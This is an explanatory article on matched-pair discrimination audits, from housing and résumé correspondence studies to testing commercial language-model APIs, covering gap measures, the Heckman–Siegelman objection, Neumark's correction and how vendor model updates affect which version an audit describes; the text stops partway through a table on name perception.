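# Matched-pair audits of commercial machine-learning APIs, and what happens when the system is updated during the audit

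## How paired tests measure discrimination

A matched-pair audit tests for discrimination by submitting two inputs to the same decision-maker and comparing the outcomes. The two inputs, called a matched pair, are identical except for the signal of one protected attribute, such as race or gender. Social scientists developed the method to test landlords, real estate agents and employers. Researchers now also use it on machine-learning models, including language models that vendors sell over the internet. An important difference from testing a landlord is that the vendor can replace the model while the audit is still running.

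Researchers use paired tests because a raw difference between groups is hard to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, begin with two such differences: African Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed and earned nearly 25% less. Employer prejudice could cause these differences, but so could schooling, experience or anything else that employers see and researchers don't. Comparing only workers with similar skills is a partial fix, because surveys omit so much that two workers who look alike in the data may look quite different to the person hiring. Natural experiments can help, as when the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse compared how orchestras treated women before and after the introduction of blind auditions, but they are rare. In a paired test, the tester invents applicants with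 equal qualifications, so a gap (the average difference in outcome between the two members of a pair) can come only from the attribute being tested or from chance.

### From housing visits to written applications

Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, date the first paired tests to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups began working together to test housing markets. In 1967 the research institute PEP ran a field experiment in Britain that Heath, in *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*, calls a world-first. By Oh and Yinger's dating, it was not the first in housing. PEP tested the housing market again in 1973–74 and found considerably less discrimination, an early sign that test results apply to a particular time as well as a particular market.

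An in-person paired test sends two trained people with similar profiles to make the same request. Oh and Yinger break the work into six steps:

1. Managers select testers who can pass as typical homeseekers and have no unusual traits.
2. They train the testers in the role, sometimes without revealing that the study concerns discrimination.
3. They draw a random sample of advertised homes, usually from the main local newspaper.
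4. For each home they match two testers and assign them incomes and households that qualify both for it.
5. The two contact the agent separately, close together in time but not so close as to arouse suspicion, and in most studies in random order.
6. Each tester then records what the agent said and showed, without consulting the other.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method to a national survey in 1977. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reports that about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped in matched pairs for advertised homes in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD repeated the survey in 1989, 2000 and 2012. The 2000 round, designed to measure change since 1989, comprised 4,600 tests in 23 metropolitan areas, according to HUD's *Housing Discrimination Study 2000*.

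HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports 8,047 tests in 28 areas in 2012. Agents rarely refused minority testers an appointment, but they told white renters about more available units than Black renters, by 9 percentage points, and told Black homebuyers about 17% fewer homes than white homebuyers with equivalent profiles. Comparison with 2000 was difficult because the testing protocol had to change once people started looking for housing online, and because the foreclosure crisis had changed the market.

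HUD's researchers measure unequal treatment in two ways. The gross measure is the share of tests in which the agent favored the white tester. The net measure subtracts the share in which the agent favored the minority tester. An apartment may be rented between the two visits, or the second tester may meet a busier agent, and such chance differences inflate the gross measure even where nobody discriminates. They tend to cancel out in the net measure. HUD's researchers therefore put more weight on the net measure, but they concede that it can understate discrimination, because an office where one agent favors white clients and another favors Black clients could score zero.

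In-person tests have weaknesses that better training only partly fixes. Researchers cannot randomly assign race to testers, so a difference in treatment may come from some other difference between two partners, such as manner, voice or confidence. Testers also usually know what the study is about, and Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that even a small expectation of unequal treatment could alter how a tester behaves in front of an employer. Some of this awareness is unavoidable. Oh and Yinger relate that in 1989 one agent saw an African American tester get out of the car, visibly reacted, jumped into his or her own car and drove off. HUD's trainers prepared testers in the 2000 study for such treatment so that they would not overreact and spoil the test. In-person visits are also expensive, which limits the number of tester pairs, so a single badly matched pair can largely determine the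 result.

A correspondence study replaces the two people with two written applications. The name on each application usually signals the applicant's group. Researchers assign the names at random, whereas they cannot randomly assign a live tester's group. But the study covers only the first reply to a letter or e-mail, not what happens in the office afterwards.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

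Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known correspondence study. They sent 4,870 résumés in response to just over 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs.

Bertrand and Mullainathan built the résumés from real ones on job-search websites, moved the Boston work histories to Chicago and the Chicago ones to Boston, and sorted the results into a stronger and a weaker pool. To choose names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, with 30 respondents per name, and dropped names that did not match the birth records. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were far more common among African Americans in those records,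 but many respondents did not perceive them as African American names. Each advertisement typically received four résumés, two strong and two weak, and one of each pair had an African American name. Employers who called reached a voice mailbox.

Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. An applicant with a white name had to answer about 10 advertisements to get one callback, and an applicant with an African American name about 15. The authors estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. The ratio between the two callback rates was almost the same in both cities, though Boston employers called back more often.

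Better credentials did not close the callback gap between white and African American names. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%. For African American names, the rate went from 6.2% to 6.7%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The same data look less dramatic when counted by advertisement. Employers treated the two groups equally for 88% of advertisements, mostly because they called nobody. They favored the white applicants for 8.4% and the African American applicants for 3.5%. Most tests of individual employers are therefore uninformative, and the finding depends on the imbalance among the minority of employers who treated the groups differently.

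The four résumés sent for each job had to differ, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice. The matching still holds on average, because over thousands of applications each résumé appears sometimes under a white name and sometimes under an African American one. Conditions also changed during the audit. Callback rates and the number of new advertisements dropped after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the racial gap in callbacks was the same before and after.

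Bertrand and Mullainathan list the limits of their study. A callback is not a job offer, newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job, and employers may not notice the names or may infer social class from them as well as race.

### 108 employers in five waves

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer a handful of résumés, enough to measure discrimination across a labor market but far too few to measure it at any one company. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) designed *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* to measure it at individual companies. An audit of a named commercial model similarly aims to measure discrimination by one particular system, so their study is the closer precedent.

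The researchers chose 108 large firms, nearly all from the Fortune 500, and aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each. Each of a firm's jobs was in a different county, so that no single manager or neighborhood could dominate the firm's result. The researchers planned to send each job four pairs of applications over several days. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Education, work history and other details were assigned at random, independently of race. Some vacancies closed early, but 87% of jobs received all eight applications, and the researchers sent 83,643 applications in total.

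Employers tried to contact about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average rate for Black names. That 9% gap is well below the 50% gap reported in 2004, partly because these employers contacted far more applicants overall.

Companies differed widely around this average. After correcting for sampling noise, Kline and colleagues estimated that firms' true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the mean. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a procedure that holds the expected share of false accusations to 5%, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. The gender results are more instructive for anyone auditing a single system. The average gap between men and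 women across all firms was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favored men and others favored women.

The applications went out in five waves from October 2019 to April 2021, with about 25 jobs per firm in each wave. The pandemic stopped the work from March to August 2020, and only 72 of the 108 firms took part in every wave. Hiring conditions also varied widely. In the last wave, as vaccination spread and states lifted restrictions, contact rates were about 15 percentage points higher than in the first. To report one number per firm, the researchers had to assume that each firm behaved about the same way in 2019 as in 2021. They tested that assumption in two ways.

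The simpler check is whether the average gap changed over time. White applicants had the higher contact rate in 12 of the 13 months of fieldwork, and a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that the gap was the same in all five waves. But each wave had a fifth of the applications, so its gap could be estimated only to within roughly three quarters of a percentage point either way, and the test could have missed a moderate change. The test also could not reject a constant gap relative to the contact rate. Contact rates rose too much for the gap to stay constant in both percentage points and relative terms, so the data were too noisy to show which of the two had held.

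The other check is whether firms with large gaps in one wave also tend to have large gaps in the others. A firm's measured gap in each wave combines its real behavior with luck, and luck in one wave is unrelated to luck in the next, so a pattern shared across waves must reflect real behavior that lasted. Kline and colleagues calculated how much firms differed using only this shared part and obtained a standard deviation of 1.68 points, against 1.85 when they used all the variation between firms. The ratio of the squared figures, which are the variances, is about 0.82, so about four fifths of the real differences between firms in their treatment of Black applicants persisted from wave to wave. The remainder is within the margin of error. Gender gaps were at least as stable, but the estimates for age were too imprecise to tell.

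Researchers can justify publishing a firm's result after the fieldwork ends only if the firm's behavior persists. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named the companies for the first time and graded 97 of them, three years after the last application. White applicants' contact rates exceeded Black applicants' by an average of 24% at firms with the worst grade and 3% at firms with the best.

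Other studies were published longer after their data were collected. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, analyze 36,880 applications that they sent in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, callbacks for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28% lower than for white men. For Black men the gap was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 in office and administrative work, so the figure depends heavily on which jobs a tester samples. How well these figures describe employers nearly a decade later depends on how much hiring habits have changed.

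### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a paired test measures only the first. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group disproportionately and without justification, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (Congressional Research Service, *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*, 2025). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits both kinds (U.S. Supreme Court, *Ricci v. DeStefano*).

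Kline and colleagues illustrate disparate treatment and disparate impact with two cases from 2019. In the first, employees at two stores of a retail chain told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the second, a trucking company required applicants to pass a physical ability test, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, alleged that the test had a disparate impact on women. A matched pair would detect the discrimination at the retail chain because the man and the woman would get different answers. At the trucking company, both members of a pair would be listed with the same strength, so they would pass or fail together and show no gap, even if the test excluded many real women.

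A system can show no gap in a paired test and still have a disparate impact. A gap above zero is evidence of disparate treatment, whether the employer dislikes the group or merely holds beliefs about its average productivity. Kline and colleagues think it unclear whether such statistics would win a lawsuit without other evidence, though the statistics could help build a case or direct an investigation.

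Federal agencies have recently retreated from disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission will no longer bring such cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its own rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes do not repeal Title VII, but for now they leave federal enforcement mainly concerned with disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination that paired tests detect.

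### Testing a model through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's program send inputs to a model running on the vendor's computers and receive its outputs. A company that screens résumés this way sends each one with instructions and gets back a score or a recommendation. Neither the company nor an outside tester has a copy of the model or can inspect its internal workings.

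The program sends its inputs to an endpoint, an address on the API that should serve one named model. Vendors commonly offer two kinds of name. A pinned version is a dated name, such as "screener-2026-03-01", that the vendor says will keep serving the same model. An alias is a general name, such as "screener-latest", that the vendor may point to a newer version at any time. The two names could lead to the same model in March and to different models in June.

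Language models complicate paired tests because the same input can produce different outputs. A model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probabilities the model computes. Suppose a model recommends an interview 60% of the time for a given résumé, regardless of the name on it. If a tester sends each member of the pair once, the answers will differ in 48% of pairs, and in half of those only the résumé with the white name will get the recommendation. HUD's gross measure would therefore be 24% even though the model doesn't discriminate. The net measure would be near zero over many pairs, and a tester can also estimate the 60% directly by sending the same input repeatedly.

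Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary their résumés, and Kline and colleagues had to leave a day or two between pairs, because an employer who saw the same application twice would become suspicious. Through an API, a tester can send two texts that differ only in one name, seconds apart, and resend them a thousand times at little cost. The matching is therefore exact within each pair, whereas in the résumé studies it was exact only on average.

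A tester auditing an API can't rely on the slow pace at which human institutions change. The 108 firms that Kline and colleagues tested hired through many managers in many counties, who did not all change their habits at once, so the researchers could spread their work over a year and a half and still find most of each firm's pattern in place at the end. A model behind an endpoint is a single object that handles every request. The vendor can retrain it, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each input, or change the software that serves it. Any such change that alters the distribution of outputs is an update, and it can reach all customers at once. If the vendor points an alias to a new version on a Tuesday night, the tester's program will send Wednesday's pairs to a different model under the same name, and it may run without an error.

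## Deciding what to measure

Before sending any query, an auditor has to choose which quantity to estimate, which output to record and which version of the model the result will describe. These choices determine which inputs to send and how many, so they are hard to correct afterwards.

### The gap, error rates and the adverse impact ratio

People use "bias" for at least three quantities. One is the gap in the system's output within matched pairs, which an auditor can estimate using invented applicants, without knowing who deserves the job.

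Comparing error rates shows how often the system is wrong about real people in each group. Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis systems, measured error rates on photographs. Measuring error rates requires a correct answer for every person. In hiring there usually isn't one, because a candidate's qualifications are hard to measure, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*.

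The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the comparison group, usually the most selected one. Calculating it requires a pool of real applicants but no correct answers. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate such a ratio and to publish it. The law does not require employers with a low ratio to do anything further. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months.

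A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a warehouse has 100 white and 100 Black applicants and uses one of three models to choose whom to interview:

- The **certificate model** ignores names and recommends everyone who lists a forklift certificate. In each group 60 people could do the job. Of these, 54 white and 36 Black applicants have the certificate, and nobody else does.
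- The **accurate model** recommends exactly those who could do the job. In its pool they are 60 white and 40 Black applicants.
- The **name-penalty model** has a pool with 40 qualified white and 50 qualified Black applicants. It recommends every qualified applicant with a white name but rejects one in five of those with a Black name.

| Model | Gap within matched pairs | Qualified applicants rejected (white / Black) | Adverse impact ratio |
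|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0 | 10% / 40% | 0.67 |
| Accurate | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0.67 |
| Name-penalty | 9 points | 0% / 20% | 1.00 |

The certificate model passes a paired test and fails on both other measures. The accurate model fails only on the adverse impact ratio, because its two groups of applicants differ. The name-penalty model has a perfect ratio because its Black applicants are stronger on average, which hides the penalty. An auditor would find the 9-point gap by putting both kinds of name on all 200 résumés. The gap would be 20 points on the 90 qualified résumés and zero on the rest, so the average depends on which résumés the auditor uses.

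The certificate model resembles the policy in *Griggs*, the 1971 case. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company, and Black employees who could do the work were less likely to have one. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, use the case to separate two components of unequal treatment. Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker can see is the same. Systemic discrimination arises when equally qualified people differ in diplomas, test scores or references because of what happened to them elsewhere. The two add up to total discrimination, and a correspondence study measures only the direct part. To measure the total, a researcher must first decide whether "equally qualified" means having the same diploma, the same ability to do the job, or the same start in life.

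Most of a disparity can be systemic. Bohren and colleagues asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs: one with white names, one with Black names and equally good work experience, and one with Black names and the weaker experience that Black applicants would have after facing the hiring discrimination measured in an earlier audit. Managers rated the third set about 20% of a standard deviation below the first. When experience was equal, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. A standard paired test would have compared only the résumés with equal experience and missed most of the disparity. An auditor could give a model the same three sets.

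Removing names from the input guarantees a name gap of zero but leaves other cues to race and gender. An applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, or write in a dialect associated with one ethnic group. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and gender from applications after redacting the obvious signs. For this reason, *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats most audit studies as tests of blindness, that is, of whether a decision-maker uses the attribute directly. It warns against taking a pass as proof of fairness.

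Even blindness is hard to define. The chapter describes a study in which 38 testers bargained for cars at about 150 dealerships, wearing similar clothes and following a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. The researchers did not standardize accent, which is arguably part of what dealers respond to when they respond to race. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) cites a similar argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that race and gender are isolated attributes that an experimenter can vary without changing anything else about a person. The auditor should therefore describe the result as the effect of the particular signal, such as a name, and list what stayed fixed.

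### Scores, decisions and rankings

If a model scores résumés, the auditor can record the score or only whether it clears a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a Black name lowers every résumé's score by 1 point. With the cutoff at the average score for white names, 50.0% of résumés pass with a white name and 46.0% with a Black name. Raising the cutoff by 20 points lowers the rates to 2.3% and 1.8%. The gap in pass rates shrinks from 4 percentage points to half a percentage point, but the Black pass rate falls from 92% of the white rate to 79%, even though the score gap is still 1 point.

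A gap in scores is easier to detect than a gap in decisions, and it doesn't depend on where each customer sets the cutoff. A gap in decisions measures what happens to applicants, but only at one cutoff. An outside auditor who doesn't know the customers' cutoffs should record scores and then calculate pass rates at several plausible ones.

Adverse impact ratios are just as sensitive to the cutoff. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as a pass, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If a 4 also counted, it selected white applicants more often, and if a 3 counted as well, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but they illustrate how the choice of cutoff can reverse the result. *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender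 disparities"* extends the analysis to 11 models, almost all of which could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. In the matched comparisons, score gaps corresponded to hiring-rate differences of a few percentage points, and the largest occurred at the highest cutoffs.

Some customers ask for a ranking instead. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. When the four applications were identical except for the race signaled by the candidates' names, the models ranked them as tied every time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby. Ranking identical applications therefore gave no estimate of the names' effect, and the researchers had to vary the candidates' quality to get one. They conclude that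 an audit certifies only the format and wording it tests, so an auditor should use the format that customers use.

The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter. For a follow-up round, Vohra and Ravikiran set a limit of 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity that an earlier study had reported. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty that large. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so finding no gap there doesn't rule out a penalty of 0.067.

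### The Heckman-Siegelman objection

Another weakness of yes-or-no decisions is that a paired test can find a gap where nobody discriminates, even with perfectly matched résumés. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed this in 1993, and *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) derives it from a simple model of hiring.

An employer judges an applicant's productivity as the sum of two parts. One is βX, where X is the quality visible on the résumé and β is the weight the employer gives it. The other is U, which covers everything the résumé leaves out. The employer offers an interview if the sum exceeds a threshold c. An employer who discriminates against Black applicants also adds a penalty γ, which is a negative number. The hiring rules are:

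- White applicant: interview if βX + U > c
- Black applicant: interview if βX + U + γ > c

The researcher gives both applicants the same X. Assume that U averages zero in both groups and follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ_W for white applicants and σ_B for Black applicants. The chances of an interview are then:

- White applicant: Φ((βX − c) / σ_W)
- Black applicant: Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ_B)

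Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The researcher wants to know γ but observes only the two interview rates. If σ_W and σ_B differ, the rates can differ even when γ is zero.

For example, let γ be zero, and let U have a standard deviation of 1.25 in one group and 1 in the other.

| Résumé quality (βX) | Pass rate, standard deviation 1.25 | Pass rate, standard deviation 1 |
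|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the threshold | Φ(−0.8) = 21.2% | Φ(−1) = 15.9% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 unit above the threshold | Φ(0.8) = 78.8% | Φ(1) = 84.1% |

The more varied group appears to have a 5.3-point advantage when résumés are weak and a 5.3-point disadvantage when they are strong. An applicant with a weak résumé passes only if the unseen qualities are unusually good, and an applicant with a strong résumé fails only if they are unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the more varied group.

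Researchers rarely know how their résumés compare with the ones an employer normally receives, and they don't know which group the employer thinks varies more. They therefore can't tell whether the problem inflates or shrinks their estimate.

The derivation requires decisions to vary between employers, but an employer reading a paper application can't see U, so all employers applying the same rule to the same résumé should reach the same decision. Neumark suggests that decisions may vary because firms differ in how much the unseen qualities matter to them, or because employers guess at those qualities with some error.

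Neumark gives two reasons for not counting a gap of this kind as discrimination. To his knowledge, legal writers had not treated assumptions about a group's variance as discriminatory. He also thinks the gap is an artifact of sending résumés from a narrow range of quality and would not carry over to the employer's real applicants. The legal reason is open to dispute because federal regulations direct employers to consider individuals on their own capacities and not on characteristics generally attributed to the group, and greater variability looks like such a characteristic. The second reason is stronger. If the name changes the decision on the test résumés, the effect is real for those résumés, but its size and even its direction may be different for résumés of another quality.

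### Neumark's correction and the reanalysis of ten studies

Neumark solves this by deliberately varying the quality of the résumés. In a group whose unseen qualities vary more, the visible ones have less influence on who passes. In the example above, replacing the weak résumé with the strong one raises the pass rate by 57.6 percentage points in the more varied group and by 68.2 in the less varied group.

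The ratio of the standard deviations can be calculated from these responses. When the response rates are converted back into the z values inside Φ, the better résumé moves the more varied group from −0.8 to 0.8, a change of 1.6, and the other group from −1 to 1, a change of 2. Dividing 2 by 1.6 gives 1.25, the true ratio. Multiplying the more varied group's −0.8 by 1.25 gives −1, the same as the other group's z value, so γ must be zero. With real data, a heteroskedastic probit model estimates the ratio and γ together.

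The method assumes that employers apply a threshold, that the unseen qualities follow a particular distribution, usually normal, and that a given credential adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups. The last assumption is the most vulnerable. An employer who discounts a Black applicant's degree would also respond less to better résumés from Black applicants, and researchers using the method would mistake this for a difference in variance. They can partly test for this if the résumés vary in several credentials. If only the variance differs, every credential's effect should be weaker for one group by the same proportion.

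Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés helped white names more than Black ones. The penalty for a Black name was about 3 percentage points before correction and between 5.4 and 8.6 points after it in his main estimates, which suggests that the original study understated discrimination. But the estimated ratio of standard deviations, between 1.15 and 1.37, was never significantly different from 1, so the data don't show that a correction was needed.

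The correction can also shrink one estimate and enlarge another within the same experiment. Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, sent about 7,000 applications from men aged 29 to 31 or 64 to 66. For retail sales jobs, the correction cut the penalty for older men from 4.4 points to 0.5, indistinguishable from zero. For security jobs, it roughly doubled the penalty, from 2.8 points to 5.8.

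Most correspondence studies can't be corrected, because their résumés don't vary in quality. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) found ten that could be. The six labor-market studies provided 13 estimates, all of which showed discrimination before the correction, but only six did afterwards. The penalty for Middle Eastern names in Sweden barely changed, from 9.5 points to 10.2. The penalty for Turkish names in Belgium disappeared. In Malaysia, a 15-point penalty for Malay applicants compared with Chinese applicants became a 24-point advantage.

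All of the estimates from the four housing studies still showed discrimination. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mainly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which an inquiry can show fairly well, whereas an employer cares about many things that an application omits.

The reanalysis weakens the evidence from hiring studies but does not overturn it. The seven labor-market estimates that failed do not establish equal treatment. The corrected penalties for Pakistani and Greek applicants in Canada were still large, at 7.6 and 16.9 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The Malaysian reversal depends on an estimate that unseen quality varies only about a tenth as much among Malay applicants as among Chinese applicants. That difference is so extreme that the hiring model may fit those data badly.

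### When the auditor can read the score

The objection depends on there being a threshold. If a model returns a numerical score, the auditor can average the scores for each name and subtract one average from the other. Differences in spread don't affect the averages, so the result estimates how the name shifts the score. Neumark makes the same point about tests that record a price quote instead of a decision.

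An auditor testing a model through an API also has more control over the résumés, which don't all have to be of the same quality. The auditor can take real résumés from the whole range that customers receive and put both kinds of name on each one. Neumark and Rich note that under their model of hiring, a study whose applicants matched the real distribution would have no such bias. If the vendor reveals only a yes or no, sampling this way is the best protection, and deliberately varying résumé quality also makes Neumark's correction possible.

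Random variation in the model's output can bring the problem back. In preliminary tests by Gaebler and colleagues, ratings of the same application varied by around 0.5 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Suppose a résumé averages 1 point below the cutoff under either name, but repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 under one name and 1 under the other. The pass rates will be 21.2% and 15.9%, as in the hiring example.

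The auditor can measure the cause here, unlike in the hiring example, by sending each input many times and comparing the spread of the scores as well as their average. The pass-rate gap is also real for résumés at that distance from the cutoff, because the model gives the two names different chances of passing. An auditor should report both the score gap and the pass rates, and avoid applying a pass-rate gap measured on weak résumés to strong ones.

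Coarse scales cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model rates a résumé 4 or 5 equally often under one name, averaging 4.5. Under the other name, its underlying scores are spread evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6, which also average 4.5. Because the scale stops at 5, the model reports each 6 as a 5, and the recorded average falls to 4.25. A scale with more room at the top reduces this effect. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. An auditor can often use these to calculate the chance of a "yes" without repeating the query hundreds of times.

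Auditors can't always turn the randomness off. Vohra and Ravikiran set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. This should make the model always pick the most probable token, but two of their endpoints still added randomness that the researchers couldn't control.

### Which version the result describes

Each version of the system has its own gap, where a version is everything that stays fixed between one update and the next. This version-specific gap includes only pairs whose two outputs both come from that version. For a yes-or-no output, it is a difference between two probabilities. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines discrimination at a single job in the same way, as unequal chances of a callback for Black and white applicants. Under this definition, an employer who would have treated the two groups differently discriminates even if it happened to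 call none of the test applicants. Likewise, a version can have a gap that does not show up in a handful of pairs.

If the vendor updates the system, the auditor can average the gaps for each version. Weighting each version by how long the vendor served it gives a period-average gap, and weighting it by how many real decisions it made gives a use-weighted gap.

Suppose an alias pointed to version A for the first 20 days of a month and to version B for the last 10. Version A recommends white names 6 percentage points more often than Black names, and version B recommends both equally often. The period-average gap is (20 × 6 + 10 × 0) / 30, or 4 points. If employers sent 1,000 applications in the first 20 days and 4,000 in the last 10, the use-weighted gap is (1,000 × 6 + 4,000 × 0) / 5,000, or 1.2 points.

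| Quantity | Result in the example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Version-specific gap | 6 points for A, 0 for B | Version A favors white names, and version B does not. |
| Period-average gap | 4 points | At a random moment in the month, the service could be expected to favor a white name by 4 points. |
| Use-weighted gap | 1.2 points | Across the month's actual applications, a white name was worth 1.2 points on average. |

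A customer choosing a pinned version needs the version-specific gap, as does a researcher who wants to repeat the test. The period average suits a complaint about a service that the vendor sells under an alias. A regulator estimating how many people a system harmed needs the use-weighted gap, but the weights come from vendors' and customers' traffic records, which an outside auditor usually can't access. An adverse impact ratio that an employer calculates from a year of real decisions already weights versions by use, so it may cover a different mix of models than a paired test run in one week.

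An average can also hide discrimination. If one version favors men by 5 points and the next favors women by 5 points, the average gap over equal periods is zero. Kline and colleagues measured gender gaps that canceled out across companies in the same way.

The version-specific gap is therefore the best primary target. With the right weights, an auditor can calculate either average from the version-specific gaps, but can't recover them from an average alone. The auditor must also record which version each result describes. Gaebler and colleagues list the exact model names they used, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". But even an exact name doesn't identify the vendor's hidden instructions or serving software. For the two models in their study that anyone can download, Vohra and Ravikiran also fixed which service ran the model.

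## Building matched inputs

To build a matched pair, an auditor takes one document, such as a résumé, and makes two copies with different names. The first correspondence study covered 128 job postings in Britain in 1969. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis 2018) reports that the researchers stressed the need to control every difference between candidates, even the handwriting. Text sent through an API has no handwriting, but the copies can still differ in unintended ways. The auditor may overlook a pronoun, or choose a surname that suggests a birthplace as well as a race.

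The work has six steps:

1. Write or collect base documents that resemble what customers send.
2. Remove details that would reveal or contradict the attribute, and put placeholders where the name, title and pronouns will go.
3. Choose a set of names for each group, using records of who has each name and surveys of how people perceive it.
4. Draw names at random for each document and fill in the placeholders.
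5. Compare the two copies with a program to confirm that only the intended words differ.
6. Run a manipulation check, which tests whether the model perceives the attribute that the name should signal.

Auditors usually signal race through a name because real applications rarely state race and models may refuse prompts that do. *What's in a Name?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 often refused such prompts.

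### Invented templates and real documents

An auditor who invents the documents controls every word. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, from invented profiles of 40 to 75 words. They banned names, pronouns, ages, locations, and any employer or school that might suggest a demographic group. A program searched each profile for gendered or age-related words, and the researchers checked every flag by hand, including one for a "40-year-old" parking structure. They made borderline cases the largest category because a name is unlikely to change the decision on a clearly strong or clearly weak applicant.

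Invented profiles may leave out information that a real decision requires. A loan underwriter who reviewed the lending profiles rated them an average of 2.92 out of 5 for having enough information. The hiring reviewer could not judge three profiles because they omitted the job's seniority.

Adapting sample résumés is a compromise. For *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), Armstrong, Liu and colleagues took ten résumés from a public database, one per occupation. They removed locations and signs of race or ethnicity, adjusted the dates and put everything in the same format. A university careers office then checked that each résumé was realistic for the job.

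Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications, which took more work. They replaced each applicant's name, college, title and pronouns in both the résumé and the interview transcript. They edited the transcripts because applicants for teaching jobs often quote students or colleagues addressing them. They also removed mentions of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, and of the applicant's ethnic background or appearance. They assigned each application one of three large Texas universities at random, regardless of race, since a historically Black college or a women's college would also have signaled race or gender. They deleted the locations of jobs held during college because a job in another city would have contradicted the new university.

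Cues that survive redaction, such as dialect, are the same in both members of a pair, so they don't create a gap on their own, but they can weaken the signal from the name. If a transcript is in a distinctively Black dialect, the model may classify the speaker as Black whatever the name is.

Real documents are better when an auditor can get them, because the gap depends on résumé quality and may also change with realistic context. Gaebler and colleagues got theirs through a public-records request. Templates contain no personal data, so they are better for a test that other people will rerun.

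### Choosing the names

Auditors should check how people perceive a name as well as who has it, but few researchers have done so. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race, and only 17.5% had tested how people perceived those names. Gaddis then asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. The answers depended heavily on the surname:

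| First name | Intended race perceived, matching surname | No surname | Surname of the other group |
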